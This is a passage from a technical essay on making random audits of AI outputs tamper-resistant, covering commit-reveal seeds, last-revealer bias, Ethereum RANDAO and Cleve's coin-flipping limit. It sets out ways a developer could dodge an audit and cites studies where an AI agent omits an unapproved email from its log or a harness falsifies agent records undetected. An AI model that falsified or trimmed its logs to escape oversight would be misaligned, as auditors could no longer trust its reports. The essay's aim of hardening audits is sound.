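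The two modes can differ more when the sample is tiny. With 100 outputs, 50 of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1%, batch mode detects a problem with probability 0.500 and per-item mode with probability 0.395. Per-item mode does worse because it picks no outputs about 37% of the time, while batch mode always picks one.

An auditor might catch more problems by checking where they seem most likely. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tried this in *ReplayAudit*, for audits of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that a client pays an outside provider to do. The provider seals a record of every training step, and the auditor then recomputes a random selection. Their design takes the randomness from a later drand value, though the prototype generated it locally. If the auditor picks 10 of 200 steps, with every step equally likely to be chosen, the same formula gives a 5% chance of detecting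 one bad step and a 41% chance of detecting at least one of ten.

Xia and colleagues then drew part of the sample from the steps with the most unusual reported figures. In their test runs, that group contained 9 of 15 steps with a tampered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps where the provider had skipped the update. Among audits with at least a 90% chance of picking a bad step, the targeted audit took 49% and 67% less time than an even draw in two settings with tampered learning rates, but 38% more in a setting with skipped updates. The researchers set the sample sizes knowing which steps were bad, which a real auditor would not know. The provider also reports the figures that guide the search and could smooth them to look ordinary. An auditor of chatbot replies who relied on the developer's safety flags would have the same problem.

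### Hidden draws

A developer with an unfavourable sample can try again, which cryptographers call *grinding*. It can swap two entries on the list, change the salts or add a dummy item, and each new version has its own h_c and therefore its own sample. It can register several versions and show the auditor only the receipts for the best one. The anchor rule doesn't prevent this, because all the versions can carry the same anchor.

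If a single draw catches the developer with probability P, the chance that at least one of g draws misses every bad output is

1 − P^g

With ten bad outputs, P is 0.653, so the chance of escape rises from 0.35 with one draw to 0.88 with five. With fifty bad outputs, the absolute increase is much smaller, from 0.0045 to 0.022.

In an election audit, observers can watch officials roll the dice, and *SOBA* (2011), a procedure for such audits, specifies that "the seed should be selected only once". Registering a list online is quick and private, so a second attempt is harder to notice. Repeated attempts can also be innocent. The NoCherry project's overview suggests that someone with a single file, such as a model, commit it repeatedly at a 10% rate until the beacon selects it. The file has about a 65% chance of being selected within ten commitments.

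To limit hidden draws, the auditor and the developer agree beforehand on a name for the audit, made up of the developer's public key, a title and a sequence number. Each server registers only one list under a name, and the name stays taken even after the server deletes the list. The auditor demands receipts for the same h_c from all its required servers. As long as at least one of these servers enforces the one-list rule, at most one list can get receipts from all of them.

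The developer can still try to avoid a sample it dislikes. The beacon value is public, so the developer knows its sample as soon as round a + 2 appears, before the auditor has seen a receipt. It can then throw the receipts away, claim that a server failed to respond, and ask to start again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues admit that their tests make this excuse plausible, since some lists did not complete at every server.

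The auditor therefore asks each required server directly what it holds under the agreed name. If any server has a list signed by the developer, the audit uses that list, and the developer must complete the audit or fail it. The auditor allows a new name only if every server answers and none has the old one on record. An honest developer can therefore fail the audit because of a genuine fault at one server. Selecting the sample with a later round than a + 2 would reduce such failures by giving the list more time to arrive.

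The developer might quit after seeing an unfavourable sample, a problem Blum also worried about in coin flipping. The auditor can counter this here because the beacon publishes its value whether or not the developer cooperates, and the servers have already recorded the list.

The name rule doesn't protect an auditor who accepts any name or key, because a developer can create new keys for free. Karamuk and colleagues leave audit organisers to tie each key to an accountable party. In their planned video benchmark, each institution joins by invitation and runs one node under one identity. An auditor examining a single known developer could write the developer's key into the contract.

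### Outputs that never reach the list

The developer needs none of these tricks if it can leave the ten bad outputs off the list. The signatures will be valid and the beacon will pick a fair sample of the remaining outputs, but the auditor will find none of the bad ones. Karamuk and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the listed items, and that the organisers must establish by other means that the list is complete.

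Adding entries can help a dishonest developer too. Educated Guesswork notes that a tax authority could enter the same person many times under different salts to raise the odds of auditing them, and outsiders would see only unrelated values. A developer could dilute bad outputs the same way, by adding copies of clean ones. If it doubled the list to 2,000 entries and the auditor still read 100, the detection probability would fall from 65% to about 40%. For taxpayers, Educated Guesswork proposes a *verifiable random function*, a keyed calculation that gives each person exactly one valid entry and a proof that it is theirs. This stops duplicates but not omissions, and the post reports no simple way to detect a missing taxpayer without a separate list of valid identities.

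Stronger signatures on the developer's own log would not show whether the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an AI agent sends two emails, both with the required approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no rule that reads only the log can correctly certify that every email had approval. Telling the two histories apart requires a record from another source, such as the mail gateway.

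In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents. The program that runs such an agent also writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers made one such program falsify its records in 28 runs, omitting a model reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The program protected each record with a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the one before, and the chain passed verification every time.

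Careful reading did not make up for this. In a separate test with 115 altered records, the most discerning of three AI models flagged 49% of them and a human panel flagged 37%. An independent ledger of the messages passing to and from the model exposed 64 of 66 alterations in another set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The ledger also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had unintentionally dropped some of the model's requests from its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, so a developer's log can be incomplete even if the developer is honest.

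Election officials treat checking that the list is complete as a separate job. Their list is the *ballot manifest*, which states how many ballots exist and where they are stored. Rivest's *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) assumes that the manifest is correct and leaves proving it to a *compliance audit*, which checks the paper trail. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) lists what such an audit examines, including registration records, the books that voters sign, physical security and the logs of who handled the ballots. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) calls a sampling audit "mere theater" if there is no strong evidence that the paper trail is accurate.

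Small errors in the manifest can void an election audit's guarantee. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026), this can happen when the errors are about as large as the winning margin. If the winner leads by 1%, errors of about 1% in the ballot counts can be too much. The running case is just as sensitive because the ten bad outputs make up 1% of the list.

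Counting every ballot by hand gives an accurate manifest, but Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states with moderate margins it takes up 95% to 99% of the total audit time. They propose that officials instead estimate the size of each batch by weighing it or measuring the stack, and check the voting machines' more precise counts against those estimates. Officials would then count a random selection of batches by hand. For California and a 3% margin, their model predicts that this would make the most efficient kind of audit about 438 times faster.

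An AI audit needs an equivalent of the voters' sign-in book, a record of outputs that the developer does not control. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, places independent witnesses at points that every action must pass, such as calls to the model. Each witness numbers its entries in sequence, so a missing entry shows up as a gap. In the market that Lin and Zhang propose, the worker and the operator both sign a receipt for each job, and a missing receipt starts a dispute. Customers' receipts could serve a similar purpose in a chatbot audit if enough customers kept them and were willing to hand them over.

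*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, 2026 draft) proposes a more ambitious approach, which is to hash all of the data centre's traffic. Both sides must be able to trust or monitor the device that does the hashing. The auditor could then compare the developer's list with a record made as the replies went out. The proposal focuses on replies to outside customers, so it would not cover outputs that the developer's own staff generate and use inside the data centre.

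## Drawing a seed by commit and reveal, and what the last reveal can change

Suppose the developer has fixed its 1,000 outputs, and the developer and auditor now want to make the seed themselves. Choi and colleagues compare the simplest method to rock-paper-scissors. Everyone announces a random number at the same moment, and the sum is the result. But messages on a network can arrive late, and a player who has heard all the other numbers can choose one that produces any result it wants. The parties therefore commit to their numbers before revealing them.

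### Two secrets and one seed

The two-party version, which Mell, Kelsey and Shook (2017), in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, describe with Alice and Bob, works like this for a developer and an auditor:

1. The developer picks a long random number D and publishes its hash. The auditor does the same with a number A.
2. Once both hashes are public, each side publishes its number.
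3. Each side hashes the other's number and compares the result with the hash from step 1.
4. If both match, the seed is D ⊕ A.

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ.

To see why one honest number is enough, shrink the numbers to two bits. Suppose the developer cheats and always picks 10, while the auditor picks one of the four possible numbers at random:

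| Auditor's number | Seed if the developer picked 10 |
|---|---|
| 00 | 10 |
| 01 | 11 |
| 10 | 00 |
| 11 | 01 |

Every seed appears exactly once, so each has a one in four chance. If the developer had picked 00, 01 or 11 instead, the seeds would appear in a different order but still be equally likely. The same argument applies if the developer is honest and the auditor cheats.

However, the cheating party's number must not depend on the honest party's number. The commitments nearly ensure this, because the auditor's hash hides A and the developer's hash prevents the developer from changing D later. But a developer that commits second could copy the auditor's hash without knowing the number behind it, wait for the auditor to publish A, and then publish A as its own number. The seed would be A ⊕ A, which is always zero, so the developer could have arranged its outputs for that seed before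 fixing the list.

Including each party's name in its commitment prevents one party from passing off a copy of the other's commitment as its own. In *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu, 2026), each participant hashes its own address together with its secret, so a copied commitment fails the check under anyone else's address. The parties can also compute the seed by hashing the two numbers together instead of using exclusive-or. A developer who copied the auditor's commitment then couldn't predict the seed before the auditor revealed A.

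### The last reveal

One side still has to publish its number first. Suppose the auditor publishes A. The developer already knows D, so it can compute the seed, apply the public sampling rule and look up the 100 selected outputs. If it has read its own log, it also knows whether any of the ten bad outputs are among them. If none are, it publishes D and the audit goes ahead. If one is, such as output 417, the developer can withhold D while nobody else knows the seed.

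Choi and colleagues call this the *last-revealer attack*. Mell and colleagues describe how the last revealer could "hit the reset button" and claim that a system failure destroyed the number. Choi and colleagues point out that other participants cannot distinguish the attack from an honest participant going offline. Bonneau describes all distributed beacons as "essentially patches to the last revealer attack". Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot eliminate it entirely with ordinary commitments and messages, though functions that are deliberately slow to compute can get around this limit.

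Commitments greatly reduce what a cheat can achieve, because the last revealer can only publish its number or refuse. Mell and colleagues distinguish *control* (setting the result) from *influence* (making favourable results more likely). The last revealer has only influence, but that may be all it needs. In their example of an election audit, an attacker who has tampered with some polling sites mainly wants to change the selection when it would include one of those sites. Similarly, a developer with ten bad outputs mainly wants to change the sample when it would include one of them.

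### What happens after a missing reveal

How much the developer gains by refusing depends on what the parties have agreed to do next.

They might throw away both numbers and draw again. Suppose they allow one restart and must use the second seed whatever it is. A developer who refuses whenever it dislikes the first sample then has two chances to get a clean one. The formula that Karamuk and colleagues use for repeated draws applies, with g = 2 and a detection probability P of 0.653, so the developer escapes with probability

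1 − P² = 1 − 0.653² = 0.574

The chance of escape therefore rises from about 35% to 57%, a bias of 23 percentage points. The developer can't pick the sample it wants, and in the remaining 43% of cases both samples would expose it. The same calculation for other numbers of bad outputs gives:

| Bad outputs among 1,000 | Escape with one draw | Escape with a choice of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
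| 5 | 0.590 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.574 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.009 |

Refusing to reveal helps the developer most when there are only a few bad outputs, and hardly at all when there are fifty. If the parties set no limit on restarts, the developer can keep refusing until it gets a sample with no bad outputs. With ten bad outputs, this takes about three draws on average.

Another rule leaves out the missing number and uses A alone as the seed. Mell and colleagues note that a party that refuses to reveal its number still influences the result, even when the others exclude it from the new calculation. Once the auditor publishes A, the developer can compute both possible seeds, A and D ⊕ A, and compare their samples. Its chance of escape is again 57%. This rule is slightly better for the developer than a restart because, if both samples contain bad outputs, it can choose the less damaging one,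 whereas a restart makes it give up the first sample before seeing the second.

Leaving the number out also exposes an honest developer to a dishonest auditor, because one honest random number protects the draw only if it is part of the seed. If the developer's computer really fails, the seed is A alone, and the auditor may have chosen A to produce a particular sample.

Ferreira and colleagues propose a variation of their lottery that uses a participant's commitment in place of its secret if the participant doesn't reveal the secret, so nobody can stop the draw by refusing. The last participant to reveal can still choose between two seeds if it knows both values, although Ferreira and colleagues argue that this knowledge gives no strategic advantage because a participant can't change either value after committing. To prevent an informed choice, the lottery also mixes in the hash of a future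 blockchain block. Nobody knows the hash until after the deadline for revealing, so a participant can't compute either seed when deciding whether to reveal. A developer and an auditor who draw the seed alone have no such outside value, so under this rule the developer could still choose between two seeds, just as it could if an unrevealed number were left out.

The parties could also cancel the draw. In the basic protocol that Choi and colleagues describe, a failed check ends the draw without a seed. The developer then can't get a second sample, but it can block the audit. With ten bad outputs, it would want to do so 65% of the time, whenever the sample included any of them. Anyone who looked only at completed audits would see a perfect record. To remove this incentive, the parties could count a cancelled draw as a failed audit, as Karamuk and colleagues do with abandoned ones. An honest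 developer that lost its number would then also fail.

### When the auditor reveals last

If the developer publishes its number first, the auditor has the same choice between two seeds. An auditor who wanted to report a problem would accept a sample with at least one bad output and refuse a sample with none. With one restart, this would raise its chance of finding a bad output from 65% to 88%.

The auditor would need inside information to do this, because before the sample is opened it sees only salted hashes and can't tell which outputs are bad. Less specific knowledge could also help. For example, if the auditor knows that outputs 400 to 450 were written for one large customer, it can refuse samples that contain few of them.

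Either side can therefore gain by waiting for the other to reveal first. Ferreira and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that participants in a lottery cannot know beforehand who will reveal last. With only two parties, though, once one publishes its number, the other knows that it is last.

### What a refusal gives away

Although a developer may try to hide extra registrations of its list from the auditor, its refusal to reveal will be visible because the record will contain a published hash without a matching number. Mell and colleagues report that NIST's beacon format, which lets several beacons combine their values by commit and reveal, relies on this visibility. The format leaves reputation to deter refusals, since a beacon that often fails to reveal will come to look unreliable.

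Reputation is less useful when an auditor draws only one seed a year. A developer with ten bad outputs would refuse 65% of the time, and an honest one would refuse only when something broke, so even a single refusal is suspicious. But it is not proof, because without D, which the developer never published, the auditor cannot work out which sample the developer rejected or whether that sample contained anything bad.

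Mell and colleagues propose a way to make a participant's claim that it lost its number less believable. The participant generates its numbers in advance as a chain, in which each number is the hash of the one it will publish next. It backs up the starting value elsewhere so that it can recompute all the others after a system failure. It can still refuse to publish a number, but it can't plausibly claim that a crash destroyed it.

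### How Ethereum's validators draw lots

Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks, gives some participants a chance to influence a random draw every 6.4 minutes. The participants, called *validators*, deposit money for the right to add blocks of transactions and earn rewards. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) puts their total deposits at roughly $80 billion. The network divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an *epoch*. In each slot, one validator, the *proposer*, may add a block. A running random value called RANDAO determines which validator gets each slot.

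To update Ethereum's RANDAO value, each proposer signs the current epoch number with its private key, hashes the signature, and combines the hash with the current value by exclusive-or (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024, *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*). The value at the end of one epoch determines the proposers for the epoch after next. An older design used explicit commitments, but signatures replaced them because every validator already has a secret key to sign with (eth2book.info, *Part 2*). A proposer has only one valid signature for each epoch, so it can't try several and keep the best.

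A proposer can, however, skip its slot, which leaves the value unchanged, as if it had contributed a string of zeros (Do, Tran and Le, 2024, *RANDAO-based RNG*). Ethereum therefore uses the rule that leaves out a missing number. The proposer in the last slot of an epoch can compute the value with and without its own contribution and choose the one it prefers. A staking company that controls the last two slots has four options, and one that controls the last k slots has 2^k. Earlier slots don't help if an honest proposer comes after them, because nobody else can predict how that proposer's signature will change the value.

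A proposer that skips a slot loses the reward for that block but may get more slots in a later epoch. *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, a 2023 post by Toni Wahrstätter, gives an example from epoch 184,871. Lido, the largest staking group, got 7 of the 32 slots in that epoch and could have had 16 by deliberately skipping slots two epochs earlier.

### What skipping is worth

Such opportunities are rare, so Alpturer and Weinberg calculated the best long-run strategy for one manipulator among honest validators. The manipulator must weigh the slots it gives up against the slots it will gain, and consider how many slots it will control at the end of the later epoch, which determines its next options. For a manipulator with 20% of the deposits, controlling the last slot of an epoch yields about 0.9 more slots in the long run than controlling none at the end.

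Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO* (January 2025), added a more aggressive tactic. A manipulator with slots on both sides of an honest proposer's can secretly build on its own earlier block and then publish a version of the chain that leaves the honest block out. The honest proposer's contribution to RANDAO disappears along with its block. The table shows the share of slots that a manipulator can obtain with each approach:

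| Share of deposits | Skipping its own slots (Alpturer and Weinberg) | Also removing others' blocks (Nagy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

An honest validator's share of the slots would, on average, equal its share of the deposits. A manipulator with 20% of the deposits therefore gains less than one percentage point by skipping. Do and colleagues cite an early warning by Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, that an attacker with 36% could take control of the network. Alpturer and Weinberg calculate a much milder effect, in which a manipulator with 35% gets 37% of the slots.

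The gain is also far smaller than the 23 percentage points in the running case, although a developer and a proposer in the last slot both choose between two seeds. A validator with 20% of the deposits controls the last slot in only about one epoch in five. When it does, it has to give up a block to skip, and it usually stands to gain a few extra slots. A developer who reveals last has the choice in every draw and loses nothing by refusing, unless the contract penalises it. It also doesn't need a better average, because a single clean sample is enough to pass the audit.

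Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) show that a larger prize makes manipulation more profitable. The earlier calculations treat every block as worth the same. They also consider a case in which a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a large bonus, because such a run might let a validator manipulate prices on the network. A manipulator with 30% of the deposits then earns about 10% more than it would by behaving honestly, compared with about 5% when all blocks are equal. They chose the size of the bonus as an illustration, not an estimate. Still, an audit is closer to the case with the bonus, since much of what the developer stands to gain depends on whether the sample is completely clean.

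### Whether validators do it

Validators seem to have used almost none of these opportunities. Nagy and colleagues examined Ethereum's records from September 2022 to October 2024 and found that Lido controlled at least the last slot in 47,694 epochs. In 12,883 epochs, Lido skipped none of its final slots even though it would have gained by skipping at least one.

Lido missed at least one of its final slots in 80 epochs. If it had done so on purpose, it should have received more slots than expected by chance in the epochs that those draws decided, but it received 746, slightly fewer than the expected 752. The exchange Coinbase, with 71 such epochs, received 222 slots, compared with an expected 228. Tests of seven large staking groups over the epochs in which they skipped nothing also found no statistically significant sign of manipulation.

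In two cases, Lido had removed another validator's block near the end of an epoch and later got eight slots instead of seven. Removals like these can also result from network delays, and two cases are too few to show a pattern.

Alpturer and Weinberg instead checked whether validators missed more slots at the end of an epoch than in the middle, as would be expected if they were skipping slots to influence RANDAO. Across about 125,000 epochs, validators missed 0.95% of slots on average, and the rate did not noticeably increase towards the end of an epoch. The 2026 study also describes missed slots as rare, with individual validators missing about 1% to 2% of theirs by accident.

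These tests can detect validators that skip slots habitually, but they would probably miss one that did so only once or twice for an exceptional prize. The results show that large staking groups did not routinely take the small profits available to them. They are weak evidence of how a developer would behave if it might lose a major contract over one sample.

### Why two named parties are different

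Researchers can also check Ethereum's records for manipulation in ways that an auditor can't. When a group has skipped none of its final slots, all its signatures are public, so anyone can calculate what it would have gained by skipping. Nagy and colleagues counted Lido's missed opportunities this way. When a group does skip, its signature stays secret. Researchers can still combine many such cases to see whether the group was luckier than chance would allow, but an auditor who meets one refusal in one draw has no other cases to combine it with.

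Manipulation is in one respect more dangerous on Ethereum than in an audit, because RANDAO's values determine who will produce later ones. A successful manipulator may therefore get more slots at the end of a future epoch and use them to manipulate again. According to a paper announced by IACR (2025), the International Association for Cryptologic Research, such attacks can build up over many epochs. An audit's seed does not determine who will draw the next one, so the developer's advantage does not grow in this way.

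When only two parties have committed and one number is missing, the auditor also knows who withheld it, and the contract can set that party's penalty in advance. Researchers studying Ethereum, by contrast, have to work out which of the many validators belong to the same company, and they rely partly on companies disclosing their keys.

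## What two parties can achieve without outside help

If the parties allow one restart, a developer who reveals last can raise its chance of a clean sample from 35% to 57%. A longer exchange of messages can greatly reduce this advantage, though Cleve's theorem limits by how much.

### Cleve's limit

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considers two parties who want to agree on a random bit, 0 or 1. They talk for r rounds, and in each round each party sends the other one message. At the end, each writes down a bit. If both follow the protocol, the two bits match with probability 1/2 + ε. Two unrelated coin tosses match half the time, so ε measures how much better than chance the parties agree. Cleve proved that in every such protocol at least one of them can cheat in a way that biases the other's bit by at least

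ε / (4r + 1)

In a useful protocol, the bits always match, so ε is 1/2. The smallest possible bias is then 0.1 with one round, about 0.012 with ten and about 0.0012 with a hundred. With one round, one of the parties can therefore raise the chance of some outcome from 50% to at least 60%.

A real protocol can have a much larger bias than this minimum. Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, in *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping*, put the bias of Blum's two-round protocol at 1/4 if the honest party must settle on a bit even when the other quits. Cleve's minimum for two rounds is 0.056. In Blum's protocol, a cheating party can accept a result it likes and quit otherwise. If it quits, the honest party tosses its own coin, so the cheating party gets the result it wants 75% of the time.

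The cheating parties in Cleve's proof run the honest program and choose when to stop sending messages. They don't have to break any codes, so longer keys or a better hash function would not help. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2015) notes that the limit holds whatever cryptographic assumptions the parties make.

### Why one side can always cheat

If the developer goes silent halfway through, the auditor still has to output a bit, so the protocol must include a rule for choosing one from the messages received so far. Cleve calls this bit a *default output*. Each party has one at every stage and can work it out before sending its next message.

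Before the parties exchange any messages, their default outputs are independent, like two separate coin tosses. After the last message, these are the final results, which match. The agreement between them must therefore grow during the exchange. It changes in 2r steps, because each message updates only the recipient's default output.

A message that brings the two parties' default outputs closer to agreement also gives its sender a chance to bias the result. Suppose the developer wants the auditor to end up with 0, and the developer's next message will tie the auditor's default output more closely to its own. If the developer's own default output is 0, it sends the message and then quits, leaving the auditor with a bit that probably matches. If it is 1, the developer quits without sending the message, leaving the auditor with an earlier bit that is less closely tied to the unwanted 1. A developer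 who wants a 1 does the reverse, and the auditor can use the same strategy against the developer.

There are two such strategies for each of the 2r steps, one for each bit the cheat might want. Cleve adds one in which a party quits before sending anything, to cover protocols whose starting default outputs already favour one value. This makes 4r + 1 strategies. The biases of the two strategies at each step add up to the gain in agreement at that step, so all 4r + 1 biases sum to at least ε. Their average is at least ε/(4r + 1), and at least one strategy must do as well as the average. Extra rounds lower this minimum bias because they divide the same total among more steps.

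*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) describes a version of the attack in which the cheating party can quit in only one round, fixed in advance, but still achieves at least half of Cleve's bias. A developer would therefore need only one well-timed network failure to bias the sample.

### Taking the majority of many flips

The parties can reduce the effect of a refusal to open a commitment by making the result depend on many coin flips, as in a protocol Cleve describes. If the developer is the party that opens last, it first commits to r random bits. In each round, the auditor announces a random bit and the developer then opens one of its commitments. The exclusive-or of the two bits is one flip. After r rounds, the result is whichever value came up more often. If the developer stops, the auditor continues alone, choosing the missing bits at random.

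The developer knows how each flip will turn out before it opens its bit, so it can quit when it dislikes the result. But quitting only replaces that flip with a random one, and the developer has no say in the flips that follow. A single flip changes the majority only when the others are almost evenly split. Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fair Coin Flipping* that if heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, the total of r flips usually lies within about √r of zero. The chance of a near tie, and therefore the bias, is roughly proportional to 1/√r.

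This method reduces bias slowly, since cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The idea is older than Cleve's paper, and Buchbinder and colleagues trace it to an unpublished 1985 manuscript by five cryptographers, including Blum. Cleve's proof ruled out only a bias smaller than about 1/r, so he could not say whether a better protocol existed. The question stayed open for more than twenty years.

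### Hiding the round that counts

Moran and colleagues settled it with a protocol whose bias is about 1/(4r). With ten rounds that is 0.025, roughly twice Cleve's minimum.

The parties first run a joint computation that picks a secret round number i\*, between 1 and r, and prepares a list of r bits for each of them. Before round i\*, the bits on the two lists are random and unrelated. From round i\* onwards, every bit on both lists is the same, and this bit is the result of the draw. The computation splits each bit into two shares that reveal nothing separately and gives one to each party, so neither can read its list yet. In every round, the parties swap the shares they need to read their next bits. Each share carries an authentication tag that lets the recipient detect a false share. If a party quits, the other uses the last bit it has read.

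A party can bias the result by quitting only in round i\*, after it has read the result and before the other party has. Quitting earlier leaves the other party with a random bit unrelated to anything the quitter has seen, and after round i\* the other party already has the result. The cheating party can't recognise round i\*, because a meaningless bit looks just like the real one, so it picks the right round with probability at most 1/r. Even then, the bit it leaves behind differs from the real result only half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r).

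In this simple version, the same party always reads its bit first. Moran and colleagues halve the bias by also choosing at random, within the secret computation, which party reads first. They also describe a way to cheat that biases the result by almost exactly 1/(4r), so a more careful analysis of the same protocol would not close the remaining gap to Cleve's minimum.

The joint computation requires *oblivious transfer*, in which a sender holds two messages and a receiver obtains one of them. *Quantum protocols for Rabin oblivious transfer* (2025) defines a version in which the receiver chooses which message to get and learns nothing about the other, while the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose. Oblivious transfer lets two parties compute any function of their secret inputs, although one of them may still quit as soon as it has its own output.

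Simpler tools don't appear to be enough. Maji and Wang proved in *Computational Hardness of Optimal Fair Computation* that a protocol built from public-key encryption has a bias of at least the order of 1/√r if it uses the encryption as a *black box*, without exploiting how it works inside. The same bound holds for protocols built from commitments. A developer and an auditor who only exchange hashes and later reveal the hashed values therefore can't do much better than the majority protocol.

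### From a coin to a sample of 100

An audit needs a seed with a huge number of possible values, and Cleve's theorem is about a coin. Margus Niitsoo extended it in a student report. Niitsoo (2008), in *Fairness in two-party random sampling*, observes that any random draw becomes a coin toss if one sorts the possible results into two groups. Let p be the probability of the likelier group, and q the probability that two honest parties end up with the same result. Then one of the parties can bias the draw by at least

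(q − p) / (4r + 1)

In the running case, 65.3% of seeds give a sample with at least one bad output and 34.7% give a clean one. With q = 1, the minimum is 0.347/(4r + 1), or about 0.8 percentage points with ten rounds. Niitsoo's proof is Cleve's with the even odds replaced by p, and its steps are easy to check, so little depends on the report's modest status. (Two of its later formulas have 4r − 1 in place of 4r + 1, apparently a misprint.)

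The minimum in the formula disappears if q is no larger than p, but Niitsoo points out that honest parties then get different results with probability 1 − q. If the developer and the auditor hold different lists of 100 outputs, the audit is no use to either.

Moran and colleagues' protocol also works for whole seeds. When every result is equally likely and there are N of them, their general formula gives a bias of at most about

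(1 − 1/N) / (2r)

For a coin, N is 2 and the limit is the familiar 1/(4r). For a long seed, 1/N is practically zero, so the limit is 1/(2r). The table applies these formulas to different numbers of rounds, not counting the fixed number of preparation rounds in Moran and colleagues' protocol. Biases are in percentage points.

| Rounds | Coin: minimum (Cleve) | Coin: achievable (Moran and colleagues) | Clean sample: minimum (Niitsoo) | Whole seed: achievable (Moran and colleagues) |
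|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.0087 | 0.05 |

A cheating developer could raise its 35% chance of a clean sample by 23 percentage points under commit and reveal with one restart, but by at most about half a point with a hundred rounds. It also can't stop the hundred-round audit by walking away, because the auditor always ends up with a seed.

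In theory this nearly solves the problem, and the two parties could easily each send a hundred short messages. The preparation is harder, because Moran and colleagues relied on general methods for secret joint computation, which they warned often have a large overhead, and left a practical version to later work. Two organisations that want one seed a year will probably find it easier to bring in an outsider or write a penalty into the contract.

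### What the limit takes for granted

Cleve's theorem applies only if an honest party must always produce a result, even, as Haitner and colleagues stress, after catching the other side cheating. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) attributes to Blum a weaker notion of fairness, in which a cheat may bias the coin, but only against itself. For example, if Alice and Bob are tossing a coin for a car they both want, they can agree that whoever quits loses it. Commitments are enough to make this work for two parties.

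The developer and the auditor could copy the rule by treating a missing reveal as a failed audit. It protects them less well than it protects Alice and Bob, who want opposite results, because an auditor who wants to read the outputs written for a particular customer may not care whether the developer passes. The parties also cannot safely build a long seed from many coins that are fair only in Blum's sense. A paper announced by IACR (2024) shows that combining such coins does not necessarily produce a fair draw among more than two results.

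The theorem also assumes that there is no trusted third party. Niitsoo compares real protocols with an ideal one in which a third party draws the result and sends it to both sides, then quotes the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on why such a person is hard to find. Zhuangzi argued that an arbiter who shares one side's view will favour that side, and one who shares neither view can't settle the matter. Buchbinder and colleagues note that completely fair protocols exist when a majority of the participants are honest, which is impossible with two parties if one of them cheats. Adding several outsiders could provide that majority, and they are easier to find than one whom everybody trusts.

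Cleve calculated what a party can gain by quitting, but his theorem does not account for penalties. A developer who could gain half a percentage point by quitting might still decide that it wasn't worth breaking a contract.

Slow calculations offer another way around the limit. In Cleve's attack, a cheating party works out its own default output before its next message is due. It could not do so if the calculation took long enough. Ball, Christ and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* that functions with a guaranteed delay make fair coin tossing possible even if all participants but one cheat. Earlier work had shown that no weaker assumption is enough.

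### Choosing who opens last

Cleve proved that at least one party can bias the draw, but not that both can. In his majority protocol, the power to bias the result lies with the party that opens the commitments. The other party, which announces its bits openly, has almost no influence because it must choose each bit without knowing the committed bit that will be combined with it.

A contract can therefore decide which side gets this power. If the developer must reveal its number first, it does so before it knows anything about the seed. If it refuses, an honest auditor can use its own random number alone, so the developer gains nothing by refusing. The auditor is then the one who can choose between two seeds. The simple version of Moran and colleagues' protocol allows the same arrangement with a much smaller bias. If the auditor always reads first, it can bias a coin by up to 1/(2r), and the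 developer can't bias it at all.

In most audits it is better for the auditor to open last, because the developer knows which outputs are bad and the auditor usually doesn't. But this order does not protect the developer from a dishonest auditor, or the public from collusion between them.

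## Recovering a withheld secret from encrypted shares

Whichever side reveals its secret last can choose between two seeds. To remove that choice, the developer and the auditor can each deposit their secret with outsiders before anyone reveals anything. If the developer later withholds its secret, the outsiders publish it, and the draw produces the same seed as if the developer had cooperated.

A single outsider who held both numbers could compute the seed early and leak it, so the two sides split each number into *shares* and give one share to each of several trustees. No trustee can read the number alone, but any group of them that reaches a minimum size, the *threshold*, can rebuild it. Bonneau calls this commit-reveal-recover.

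### Splitting a number with a line or a parabola

Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a secret in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the developer's secret is 7, and any two of three trustees should be able to rebuild it. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means dividing each result by 13 and keeping the remainder. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and gets the line

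p(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 13)

Trustee 1 receives p(1) = 11, trustee 2 receives p(2) = 15 mod 13 = 2, and trustee 3 receives p(3) = 19 mod 13 = 6. The secret is p(0), which the developer gives to nobody.

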